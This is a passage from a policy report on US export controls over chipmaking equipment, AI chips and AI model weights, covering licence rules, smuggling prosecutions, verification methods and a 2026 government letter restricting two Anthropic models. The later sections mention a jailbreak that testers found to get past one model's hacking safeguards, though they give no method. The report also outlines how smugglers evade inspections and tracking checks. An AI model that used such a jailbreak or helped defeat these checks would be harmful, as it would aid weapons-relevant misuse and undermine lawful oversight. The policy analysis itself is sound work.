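|---|---|---|---|
| A machine useful only for advanced chips | Licence needed because of the country | Licence needed because of the country and the use | Licence needed because of the country |
| A listed machine that suits both old and advanced chips | No licence under § 744.23 | Licence needed because of the use | Licence needed because the seller does not know |
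| An unlisted part, such as a hose | No licence | Licence needed because of the use | No licence |

A toolmaker that can't establish what a plant makes has to apply for a license (middle row, last column), which is unusual for an end-use control. But the section doesn't specify how much evidence is enough, and a toolmaker with a plausible answer from the plant's manager will probably think it knows what the plant makes.

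No licence exception is available under the facility test. Officials apply a presumption of denial to applications for Chinese-owned plants and a presumption of approval to those for plants in China whose owners are based in the United States or a close ally, such as Samsung's. If a foreign product that needs no licence would do the same job, they review the application case by case.

### Shared machines, changing plants and front companies

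A seller may know exactly which machine it is shipping and still be unable to tell what kind of chip it will make. Lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon with light, show why. The finest pattern from a single exposure is roughly

*half-pitch = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture*

where the half-pitch is half the distance between neighbouring lines and the numerical aperture describes the range of angles over which the lens gathers light. An extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and an aperture of 0.33, can print a half-pitch of about 10 nanometres. An immersion machine, the best of the older kind, shines light of 193 nanometres through a layer of water. Its aperture is 1.35, so its limit is about 36 nanometres.

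A plant can get around that limit by exposing a layer twice and placing the second set of lines between the first. This brings the half-pitch down to about 18 nanometres, which is fine enough for the closest wires on a typical 7-nanometre chip. (The name of a node no longer matches any measurement on the chip.) The technique, called multi-patterning, is slow and wasteful. *The Lithography Loophole* (April 2026), by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes it and cites estimates that a 5-nanometre process at SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, costs 40 to 50 per cent more than the equivalent at TSMC, and that as few as 20 per cent of the chips work. But SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips in 2022 without any EUV machines.

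The same is true of most other equipment. The research firm SemiAnalysis, which CSIS quotes, alleged that SMIC bought machines "for 28nm" and used them for 7-nanometre chips, and that some people at the toolmakers may have deliberately ignored this. The quoted passage does not identify individual orders, so this remains an allegation. BIS added its new red flags for chip plants soon afterwards, which is why CSIS thinks the government gave the allegation some credence.

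A plant can also change its process after the machines arrive. In April 2026 Freifeld reported for Reuters that the Commerce Department had sent is-informed letters to several toolmakers, stopping some shipments to two plants of Hua Hong, China's second-largest chipmaker. The company's website lists one of them, Fab 6 in Shanghai, as a 28- and 22-nanometre plant. According to Reuters' sources, engineers there had begun developing a 7-nanometre process in 2025 and planned to produce a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. The other plant was not on the website and was apparently still under construction.

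Neither plant easily fits § 744.23, which refers to a facility where production of advanced chips "occurs". A toolmaker could argue that no production occurs at a plant that is only developing a process or is still being built. Companies that received the letters could no longer make that argument. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Reuters that the letters would have no effect unless they also covered shipments from the toolmakers' foreign subsidiaries.

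Once a toolmaker knows that a plant has changed its process, it needs a licence to supply further parts. Because the machines need regular maintenance, this rule gives the toolmaker more influence over its customer than the seller of a server has. The rule also gives the plant a reason to keep the toolmaker's engineers away from the new line when they visit.

A buyer can use a front company to hide which plant a machine is going to, so the seller can't check what that plant makes. Industry sources told CSIS that SMIC, Huawei and the memory maker YMTC had built networks of shell companies and partners to buy American equipment. YMTC reportedly kept getting most of what it wanted after BIS put it on the Entity List in December 2022, with its subsidiary XMC as perhaps the most important channel. BIS listed XMC two years later. The sources are anonymous and gave no totals, but the dates of the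 two listings are on record.

### Violations and lawful sales

The best-documented violation involved a rule about a named company, so BIS did not have to prove what the customer made with the machines. BIS's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026) describes how Applied Materials, one of the largest American toolmakers, kept supplying ion implanters, which embed charged atoms in silicon, to a customer that BIS had put on the Entity List in 2020. The company shipped them to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and then on to China without a licence. *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026), from the law firm Fenwick, identifies the customer as SMIC and counts 56 shipments, worth about $126 million. The penalty was the legal maximum, but less than 1 per cent of the company's annual revenue.

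Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, pleaded guilty in July 2025 and agreed to pay more than $140 million for supplying a Chinese military university on the Entity List. The university was ordering under another name, and some Cadence employees had reason to know who the buyer was. In both cases officials needed to show who the customer was. Neither case tested whether BIS can prove that a toolmaker knew what kind of chip a plant was making.

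The lawful trade was far larger. In October 2025 the House Select Committee on China reported that Chinese customers had bought $38 billion of equipment in 2024 from five companies: Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. That was 66 per cent more than in 2022, when the main controls began, and about 39 per cent of the five companies' combined sales. The committee found that foreign toolmakers were selling to some Chinese companies that American toolmakers could not supply. The $38 billion includes machines for ordinary car and appliance chips, so it doesn't show how much equipment went into advanced production.

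ASML shipped 129 immersion lithography machines in 2024. Fedasiuk and Torres, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, put the Chinese share of such sales at 70 per cent, which gives about 90 machines, worth $5 billion to $7 billion. Each can process at least 275 wafers an hour, or 2.4 million a year if it never stops. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that the 90 machines could support several million wafers of 7-nanometre chips.

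That is a generous ceiling. Making a 7-nanometre chip takes more than 80 lithography steps. A plant with immersion machines has to do the dozen or so finest steps two to four times, so each wafer needs roughly 90 to 120 exposures. If the 90 machines did all of that work without a pause, they could finish about 2 million wafers a year. Huawei needs far fewer. Its reported target for 2026 is 1.6 million logic dies for AI processors. A wafer holds about 80 dies the size of the one in its Ascend 910B. If only one in five works, Huawei would need 100,000 wafers, about a twentieth of what the machines could produce.

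So the machines that China bought lawfully in a single year could, in theory, meet Huawei's needs many times over. But CSIS put SMIC's output of 7-nanometre wafers in late 2024 in the low tens of thousands a month, when the company had once expected hundreds of thousands. SMIC evidently had enough immersion machines to make more, and the shortfall more likely came from poor yields, shortages of other equipment and demand for older chips.

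Export controls have worked best on EUV machines. The Dutch government has refused to let ASML sell them to China since 2019, whatever the buyer or purpose. This is strong evidence for countrywide bans on such products, but few products are like EUV machines. ASML is the only supplier, and each machine costs $150 million to $400 million and has more than 100,000 parts. A smuggler could not easily hide one or run it without ASML's help.

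### Controlling machines by what they can do

The American Enterprise Institute wants Congress to extend that approach to the immersion machines that can make advanced chips. The government would set limits on measurable features, such as wavelength, lens aperture and overlay accuracy, and officials would presume denial of licenses for sales to any buyer in China. The toolmaker would no longer have to judge what a plant was making, nor would BIS have to prove that the toolmaker knew.

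Overlay is the error in aligning one exposure with the last. It matters more than resolution here, because multi-patterning works only if the second set of lines falls precisely between those of the first. The American control list already sets a countrywide overlay limit of 1.5 nanometres for immersion machines. Government sources told CSIS that this covers ASML's NXT:2000i and anything better, but not every older model. Fedasiuk and Torres describe current controls as depending on the node or the buyer's declared use, which is true of most equipment but only partly true of lithography. For these machines, the dispute is largely about where to set an existing limit.

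A looser overlay limit would cover more of the machines that SMIC has used for 7-nanometre chips. Chinese buyers could respond by importing components and assembling machines themselves. Fedasiuk and Torres acknowledge this. They would control vital components later, arguing that building a lithography machine from parts is much harder than buying one.

They also propose ending service for machines already in China that exceed the new limits. China has several hundred older lithography machines, so a ban on new ones alone might not affect Huawei for years. The installed machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, often from ASML. Ending this maintenance would reduce advanced production more, but ASML's engineers would also stop visiting the plants, and their visits are one of the few ways people outside China can see what a plant is doing.

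### The case against a countrywide ban

Toolmakers would lose a great deal of revenue under a countrywide ban. EconoTimes' *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue* (2026) reports that Lam Research earned $2.89 billion in China in the quarter that ended in September 2026, 35 per cent of its total. Lam spends about 11 per cent of its revenue on research, so that share of its Chinese sales comes to more than $300 million in three months. Lam said licence rules had already reduced its Chinese revenue. The rules may have slowed its growth, but it still rose from $2.3 billion a year earlier, when China accounted for 43 per cent of Lam's $5.32 billion total. China's share fell because demand from other countries grew faster, which suggests that Lam could replace some of the lost orders while the AI boom lasts.

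Other suppliers might take the business, depending on the machine. ASML makes 90 per cent of immersion machines, according to the American Enterprise Institute, and its only established rival is Japanese. Etching machines, which carve material away, and deposition machines, which add it in thin layers, are easier to replace. Industry sources told CSIS that Chinese companies were advancing faster in these than in lithography, and CSIS named South Korea as a possible alternative source of some deposition tools. If America banned sales of etching and deposition machines to China, American companies could lose business while Chinese plants bought the machines from other suppliers.

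The lead may not last even in lithography. Fedasiuk and Torres give the example of a 28-nanometre immersion machine that SMIC has been testing for 7-nanometre chips. Press reports in 2025 said a Shanghai company, Yuliangsheng, made it, so export licensing would not have stopped it. Critics of a wider ban can argue that it would give SMIC more reason to buy such machines. Supporters can answer that the Chinese government is already paying for them, and that SMIC would be unlikely to test an unproven machine if it expected to keep buying ASML's.

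A wide ban would also affect ordinary chips. Chinese plants have roughly a third of the world's capacity for older chips, including many that go into cars and household appliances. Plants can make chips of 65 nanometres and above without immersion machines, so a lithography limit would mainly hurt production of the newer of these chips, from below 65 down to 28 nanometres. Limits on etching or deposition machines could affect a much wider range. In its December 2024 rule, BIS said it had designed its controls to avoid significant harm to commercial supply chains, and conceded that "calibrated controls by their nature tend to be more complex than broader controls".

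Allied governments object mostly to American pressure. The United States claims authority over foreign-made chipmaking machines that contain even one chip made with American equipment. According to CSIS, this rule could cover every toolmaker in the world. The United States exempts exports from 33 countries, including Japan and most of the EU. The American Enterprise Institute proposes ending the exemption for lithography machines if diplomacy fails, but admits that allies might see this as overreach and that China would probably retaliate.

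### The MATCH Act in December 2026

A bill in Congress, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, would adopt much of this programme. As introduced, it covered sales of immersion machines to China and support for those already there. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026) reports that the bill gave allies 150 days to adopt matching controls before the United States acted alone.

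The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise", according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch position at a meeting on 30 November. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said afterwards that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" and that Europe's own controls had "no leakage", according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Both outlets belong to the Chinese state, which has its own reasons to publicise the quarrel, but Dutch reporting confirms it. The claim of "no leakage" is hard to judge because a lawful sale to a plant that later makes advanced chips could count as a leak, even if the government enforced its rules perfectly.

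ASML has less to lose from export controls on China than it did in 2024. China's share of its revenue fell from more than a third that year to about a fifth by late 2026, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

Congressional leaders have attached the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent they needed, agreed on 3 December, Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The text released on 8 December contains a weaker version of the MATCH Act, according to Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*. McGuire told them this version would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several advanced machines that China can now buy.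 The House had yet to vote, and Senator Ruben Gallego, who thought the proposal too broad, had said it might slip to 2027.

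## Checking where chips go and what they are used for

A toolmaker's engineers go back to a chip plant every few months to service its machines, but an AI server can run for years without a visit from its manufacturer, so an enforcer who wants to know what became of the server has to arrange a check. The check may show where the chips are, who controls them or what they are computing, but establishing one of these often doesn't establish the others. For example, a server can sit in the building named in its export documents while a barred company uses it over the internet.

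Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of ten verification methods that they think the United States could introduce within about a year.

| Method | What it checks | Who would do it | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Location | The exporter, an auditor or BIS | Low |
| Visiting the site | Location | BIS or an auditor | High |
| Watching through fixed cameras | Location | BIS or an auditor | Medium |
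| Directing a live video tour | Location | BIS or an auditor | Medium |
| Recalling chips chosen at random | Location | BIS or an auditor chooses them, and the owner sends them | High |
| Timing a chip's replies to a server | Location | The chipmaker sets it up, and the exporter or user runs it | High |
| Researching the customer more deeply | User | The exporter or an auditor | Medium |
| Auditing the exporter's customer research | User | An auditor, with BIS reviewing the results | Medium |
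| Comparing the declared use with the customer's business | Use | Mainly an auditor | Low |
| Auditing computing time | Amount of use | The cloud company, which reports to BIS or an auditor | Medium |

Methods for checking where chips are generally rate higher than methods for checking what they are used for. Three of the six location methods rate High, and none of the four use methods does. An audit of computing time measures how much computing a customer received, but not what it was for. Only the comparison with the customer's business tests the purpose, and it rates Low.

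Avellar and Grunewald rated the methods against three kinds of evader: a well-funded organisation linked to a state, a company that buys through fronts, and a broker set up to supply barred customers. High means that all three would find the method difficult to evade. A sophisticated evader could get around a method rated Medium, and one with moderate resources could defeat a method rated Low on its own. The ratings are the researchers' judgements, and they did no tests. Two of the three methods rated High, recalls and timing checks, have no enforcement record because nobody yet uses them to enforce export controls. Many of the methods also rely on independent auditors accredited by BIS, which has no accreditation system.

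### Finding the chip

The least intrusive way to check where chips are is to trace a random sample through the paperwork, from the purchase order and export filing to the carrier's tracking data and the warehouse's receipt. Software can read much of this paperwork. But smugglers can forge documents, and once a foreign reseller owns the chips, an American auditor may have no right to see the reseller's records. Avellar and Grunewald would use tracing mainly to confirm that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to barred customers.

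An inspector at a data centre can compare the serial numbers on the racks with those in the export records and check that the machines work. But the inspector needs to know which chips should be there. BIS's records show what exporters have shipped to a company over the years, not what its building should contain today, and ordinary buyers don't have to keep inventory logs. Inspectors also visit only the sites they know about. In the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on the nuclear facilities that Iraq had declared, and it missed a secret weapons programme elsewhere.

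Video costs less than a visit. Fixed cameras can watch the racks, or an employee can carry a camera around the building while an auditor gives directions. The auditor can test whether the video is live by asking for something unexpected, such as a view of a particular rack or a code held up to the lens. Avellar and Grunewald worry that an evader could substitute AI-generated video, which is one reason they rate these methods below a visit.

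Officials could also ask for some of the chips back. They would choose serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office, where staff would examine and return them. If a share *f* of the buyer's chips has gone astray and officials ask for *n* chips, the chance of asking for at least one missing chip is roughly

*1 − (1 − f)ⁿ*

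Suppose a buyer should have 4,000 chips and officials ask for 20 of them. If the buyer has diverted a tenth of its chips, there is an 88 per cent chance that the request includes a missing one. If it has diverted 1 per cent, the chance is only 18 per cent, and officials would have to ask for nearly 300 chips to raise it to 95 per cent. Recalls would therefore be good at catching a buyer that has resold most of an order, but would often miss small losses.

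Avellar and Grunewald think that recalls would add little to a data centre's work, because chips fail and need replacing anyway. They cite a study of 1,056 chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year. At that rate, a data centre with 4,000 chips would replace 18 a year, so one request for 20 would more than double the number it had to remove that year. This would still be manageable, but it would add more work than they suggest.

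### Timing a chip's replies

A timing check uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. Advanced AI chips contain a secret cryptographic key that identifies them. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip uses its key to sign a reply, and the server measures how long this takes. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back, so

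*greatest possible distance = 100 km × round-trip time in milliseconds*

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 3 milliseconds, it is at most 300 kilometres away, which is consistent with a data centre in southern Malaysia. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds over fibre. A slow reply is harder to interpret, because congestion or an indirect route can also delay replies from a chip that is where it should be. This check would need landmark servers close to the data centres it covers.

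Ordinary internet connections are slower than this theoretical limit. If the system estimates distance from ordinary speeds, an evader with an unusually fast connection can make a distant chip seem nearer. An evader who controls a landmark server can falsify the measurements. The check also works only when the chip is installed and connected, so if a smuggler diverts chips on the way to the data centre, the only sign is that they never start responding.

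Avellar and Grunewald cite low cost estimates of under $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmark servers. Engineers have built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own, which will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips. The High rating seems right for a broker who resells servers and loses control of them, but generous for a state-linked buyer that can invest in deceiving the system.

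Site visits, recalls and timing checks work best if officials know where each chip is supposed to be. BIS would need a central registry of serial numbers and owners, which it does not have. Keeping the registry up to date after resales abroad would require help from foreign companies and governments.

### Checking the user and the use

A chip's location does not identify the person using it. Avellar and Grunewald would require exporters to do more research in high-risk cases, collecting the names of a customer's directors and ultimate owners and searching company filings for links to barred organisations. Specialised software already does some of this, but its results depend on the records it searches, and a check before the sale cannot show who controls the chips a year later. A prepared cover story also makes such research much less useful, as the earlier screening calculation showed.

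An auditor could then confirm that the exporter had done the research. A dishonest exporter might hide its most doubtful customers from the auditor, so BIS would compare the exporter's reports with its licences and shipping records to look for large buyers missing from the reports.

To check what the chips are used for, an auditor would ask the customer what it planned to compute and compare the answer with the customer's annual reports, financial statements and entries in business registers. A small biology laboratory that wanted thousands of chips would attract attention. An evader can pass this check by setting up or buying a company whose business plausibly needs that much computing. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend the method for places where the risk of diversion is low, or as one check among several.

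Cloud companies have better evidence of how much computing their customers use. They already record the chips and hours they sell, and Ansari rates the use of these records for oversight as "currently deployable". An auditor could calculate a customer's total as

*operations = peak speed per chip × share of peak achieved × seconds × number of chips*

An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If 757 of them, the most that stay within the November 2026 limit, run for a year at 40 per cent of that speed, they perform about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. The audit's estimate includes running time, which the limit does not cover. But the estimate also depends on the share of peak speed the chips reach. If the cloud company can't measure that share and the auditor assumes 40 per cent when the real share is 20, the estimate will be twice the real figure.

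A provider cannot tell from the total whether the customer trained a language model or ran a recommender system. The total also covers only one cloud company, so providers would have to share information to catch a customer that spreads its work among them, much as banks share information about suspected fraud. Some of the most dangerous uses may not need much computing. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that work on weapons of mass destruction might fall below any practical threshold.

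Meters inside the chips could eventually cover private data centres as well as cloud companies. The H100 already has counters that record its operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, not to resist tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure meters, and that the meters would take another four years to become common. Even secure meters would count operations without identifying their purpose.

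### BIS's inspectors and budget

Most of these methods need someone to follow up suspicious results. Congress gave BIS about $235 million for the 2026 fiscal year, and the Trump administration asked for $450 million for 2027. That money has to cover licensing and enforcement for all dual-use products, not just chips. Avellar and Grunewald do not think even the larger sum would be enough, so they want exporters and auditors to do much of the checking.

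BIS had fewer than 600 employees in 2024. In the 2023 fiscal year it completed about 1,500 end-use checks, in which officials visit a foreign company before or after a shipment. That is about one check for every 25 licence applications it handled, and some checks were on goods that had not needed a licence. In a 2023 paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Tim Fist and Grunewald noted that one BIS officer was responsible for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Malaysia and Singapore have since become two of the main suspected routes for smuggled chips.

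Checks can be superficial. In January 2004 GAO reported on post-shipment checks for licences that the Commerce Department had approved between 2000 and 2002 for countries of concern such as China, India and Russia. The department had checked the goods under 428 of these 7,680 licences, or 6 per cent. Officials frequently did not ask whether the buyer was obeying the licence's conditions, and they often lacked the technical training to tell. Some buyers did not know the conditions. China limited access to the sites. The results of the checks had little influence on later licences. More staff would allow more checks and training would improve them, but neither would give inspectors access to a site that a foreign government has closed.

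Under a rule BIS adopted in October 2022, if a foreign government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List, which makes it ineligible for licence exceptions. After another 60 days, BIS can move it to the Entity List. BIS can therefore restrict a company without proving what happened to the goods. The rule puts more pressure on a company that wants further shipments than on one that already has the chips it needs.

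### How many chips smugglers move

There is no official count of successfully smuggled chips, so estimates vary widely. In a 2025 paper for the Center for a New American Security, Grunewald and Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia processors had reached China in three months of 2025.

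One American prosecution suggests that the bottom of the 2024 range is too low. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro, a Californian maker of AI servers, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of American AI technology to China. If an eight-chip server costs between $300,000 and $400,000, that sum would buy 50,000 to 67,000 chips. The alleged scheme lasted about two years, so this total is not directly comparable with estimates for 2024 alone. Still, this one group could have moved more chips in 2024 than the lowest estimate for all smugglers combined.

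### The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases

The three defendants are Yih-Shyan Liaw, who co-founded Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a sales manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. According to the indictment, as reported in AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), the scheme began around October 2023 and involved servers with H100, H200 and B200 chips.

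In December 2025 a Commerce Department officer came to inspect servers that the buyer in this case was supposedly storing. The servers had already gone to China, and according to the indictment, the conspirators showed the officer non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant pretended to work for the site's local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should confirm in advance who will meet them and test whether the machines run. They still rate site visits High, which is reasonable if a visit includes those steps but not if it relies on labels.

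Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the court has moved his trial from November to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which has cut ties with all three men.

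On 8 December 2026 the Justice Department unsealed an indictment alleging that a Chinese electronics executive working on behalf of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, had conspired to divert servers to China (PBS News, *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips*, 2026). The indictment expands the March case. Super Micro responded that it had long prohibited dealings with Megaspeed (DIGITIMES, *美超微回應AI伺服器轉運案 強調早已禁止與Megaspeed交易*, 2026).

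Commerce officials began examining Megaspeed in 2024, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). They asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June. Nvidia says BIS had neither put Megaspeed on the Entity List nor sent Nvidia an is-informed letter about it. In 2025 Nvidia also said it had looked into Megaspeed and found no reason to believe the company had diverted Nvidia's products.

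That position changed after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, answered questions from two House committees for 11 hours on 1 December 2026. Representative Gregory Meeks said Huang had admitted under oath that he now agreed some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China (Gioino, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, 2026). The Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority said Huang did not know or could not recall what due diligence Nvidia had done on Megaspeed. The Justice Department has subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness and is not investigating it as a suspect, according to ABC News' *Nvidia subpoenaed by Justice Department in alleged AI chip smuggling probe* (2026).

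These cases complicate the argument for objective controls. The H100 is on the control list, so nobody had to predict what a Chinese customer would do with it to know that shipping it to China required a licence. Yet the alleged scheme ran for about two years. A precise rule makes it clear whether a known shipment was unlawful, but it does not help investigators discover the shipment. The rule does help in court, because prosecutors do not have to prove that the Chinese buyers used the chips for a military purpose. They still have to prove that the defendants acted wilfully, and fake servers are good evidence of that.

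### Would location checks replace questions about use?

A countrywide licence requirement already uses a chip's destination as a proxy for its use, but officials lose track of where the chips are once a reseller has them. Location checks would help, but only where location is a good proxy for the use that worries officials.

| What happens after the sale | What a timing check would show |
|---|---|
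| A reseller sends servers from Malaysia to Shenzhen | The chips reply too slowly for Malaysia, or stop replying |
| A reseller keeps the servers in a warehouse | Nothing until someone connects them |
| The buyer sells them to another company in the same city | Probably nothing, because the distance barely changes |
| The Malaysian data centre rents them to a Chinese company | Nothing, because the chips have not moved |
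| A licensed buyer in China lets the military use them | Nothing, because the chips are where they should be |

The Chip Security Act would require checks of this general kind. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026, and it is now part of the annual defence bill along with the MATCH Act, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

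The committee's version would require each exported chip to have a "chip security mechanism" that reliably shows whether someone has illegally diverted it, as far as practicable, but would not require timing checks. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that periodic audits at the buyer's site would satisfy the definition, and that the Commerce Department would choose among the options. Rehman objects that "periodic" does not mean unannounced, so a buyer who knows the date can prepare, as the Super Micro defendants allegedly did. Company attestations are another option, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). If the department accepted attestations alone, the law would add little to the declarations that exporters already collect.

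Chipmakers have opposed the bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says that Nvidia's engineers and other representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, though they put nothing in writing. The H100 prototype and Nvidia's own project also make it hard to argue that the requirements are infeasible, at least for timing checks. It is fairer to call them untested, because nobody has tried such a system against smugglers.

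Nvidia publicly raised a different objection in August 2025, arguing that hidden access or a remote "kill switch" in its chips would give hackers a way in and damage trust in American technology. A timing check requires neither, because the chip only has to prove its identity and answer a message. But foreign customers may not accept the distinction. A few days before Nvidia's statement, Chinese regulators had summoned the company over alleged security risks in the H20 and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. If customers choose Chinese chips for this reason, the United States will lose both sales and the ability to check those customers' computers.

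The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement on new exports. Servers already abroad, including any that smugglers have moved, would not have to comply. Chipmakers could offer an update for some of these older chips, but an owner of diverted servers would have no reason to install it.

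## Applying export controls to AI models

The weights of an AI model are a computer file. A thief can copy them without removing the original, so an inspector can't detect the theft by counting, as with chips in a warehouse. Most users never receive the file. They send questions to the developer's servers over the internet and get answers back. The United States has tried to control AI models in two ways. In January 2025 it added a numerical threshold to its control list but never enforced the threshold, and in June 2026 it sent a letter to a single company.

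### A threshold for training

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created ECCN 4E091 in the AI Diffusion Rule to control the weights of "closed" models, meaning those whose developers keep the weights private. The rule imposed a worldwide licence requirement on weights whose training had taken 10²⁶ operations or more, according to a law firm's summary on JD Supra. BIS also extended the control to some weights that companies produced abroad, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. Exporters never had to comply, because BIS gave up enforcement two days before the deadline of 15 May 2025. According to Hamamoto (2026), of the Japanese firm TIMEWELL, the rule of 19 November 2026 formally removed 4E091.

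As with chip speeds, each addition or multiplication counts as one operation. For a language model, engineers usually estimate the total as

*operations = 6 × weights used per token × number of training tokens*

DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion of its weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the 10²⁶ limit. A model that used a trillion weights per token and trained on 20 trillion tokens would need 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, exceeding the limit. About 8,000 H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their peak speed would reach the limit in a year.

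A developer can easily apply this test. It has to plan the size of a training run before it books the chips, so it knows before training starts whether the model will exceed the limit. It doesn't need to know anything about who will receive the weights, and an auditor could check the reported size of the run against the developer's computing bills.

The number of operations measures how much computing went into training, not what the model can do. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, calls training compute "a screen, not a definition of risk". A developer can plan a run to finish just under the limit, much as Nvidia designed the H20. More efficient methods let later models do the same work with fewer operations. Further training after the main run, such as fine-tuning on examples of a particular task, can add a dangerous skill with very little computing. DeepSeek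 reported that V3 performed about as well as leading closed American models of 2024, but a limit of 10²⁶ operations would not have covered it because its training used far fewer.

Even if 4E091 had been enforced, it would have controlled only the model file. A foreign customer who used the model through the developer's servers would not have needed a licence, however dangerous the answers were. In June 2026 the government became worried about that kind of use.

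### The letter of 12 June 2026

Anthropic was then offering its newest model in two versions. Fable 5 was available to the general public, with safeguards meant to keep it from helping with hacking. Mythos 5, which Anthropic released to a more limited group, was the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains. (A compute threshold could not have told the two apart, since they came from the same training run.)

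Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way past Fable's safeguards, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). On 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before any foreign person could use either model anywhere in the world, including foreigners living in the United States, among them Anthropic's own employees.

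Lutnick wrote that officials feared military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises a fuller account of the government's case from David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser. According to Sacks, the jailbreak made Fable usable as a cyber weapon, the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused.

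Anthropic answered that the tester had found a narrow jailbreak that exposed a few minor software flaws. It said the government had known about those flaws before Fable's release and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. In a statement reproduced in Daring Fireball's *U.S. Government Directs Anthropic to Shut Down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), it also complained that the letter "did not provide specific details" of the concern. Without the test results, an outsider can't tell which side described the jailbreak more accurately. Both could be partly right, because a method that reveals only minor flaws in one test may reveal worse ones when somebody else uses it.

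The letter was clear about which models and people it covered, but Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Nationality is especially hard to check when customers build a model into their own products. Suppose an American bank has a coding tool that sends requests to Fable on behalf of 200 programmers. Anthropic can see that its customer is an American company, but not that 30 of the programmers are Indian or Canadian citizens. The bank itself may never have had a reason to record which of them use the tool.

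The government lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic had by then committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for releases. Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because officials had approved its users. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of "diversion risks", as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports. Anthropic restored Fable the next day. It had tightened the safeguards and offered the government wider early access to its models, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls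 on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*. Commerce did not publish the level of risk it would accept, so other developers could not learn how strong their own safeguards had to be.

### Is an answer from a model an export?

Export controls apply when somebody exports an item, and it isn't obvious what the item was here. Rozenshtein distinguishes three possibilities.

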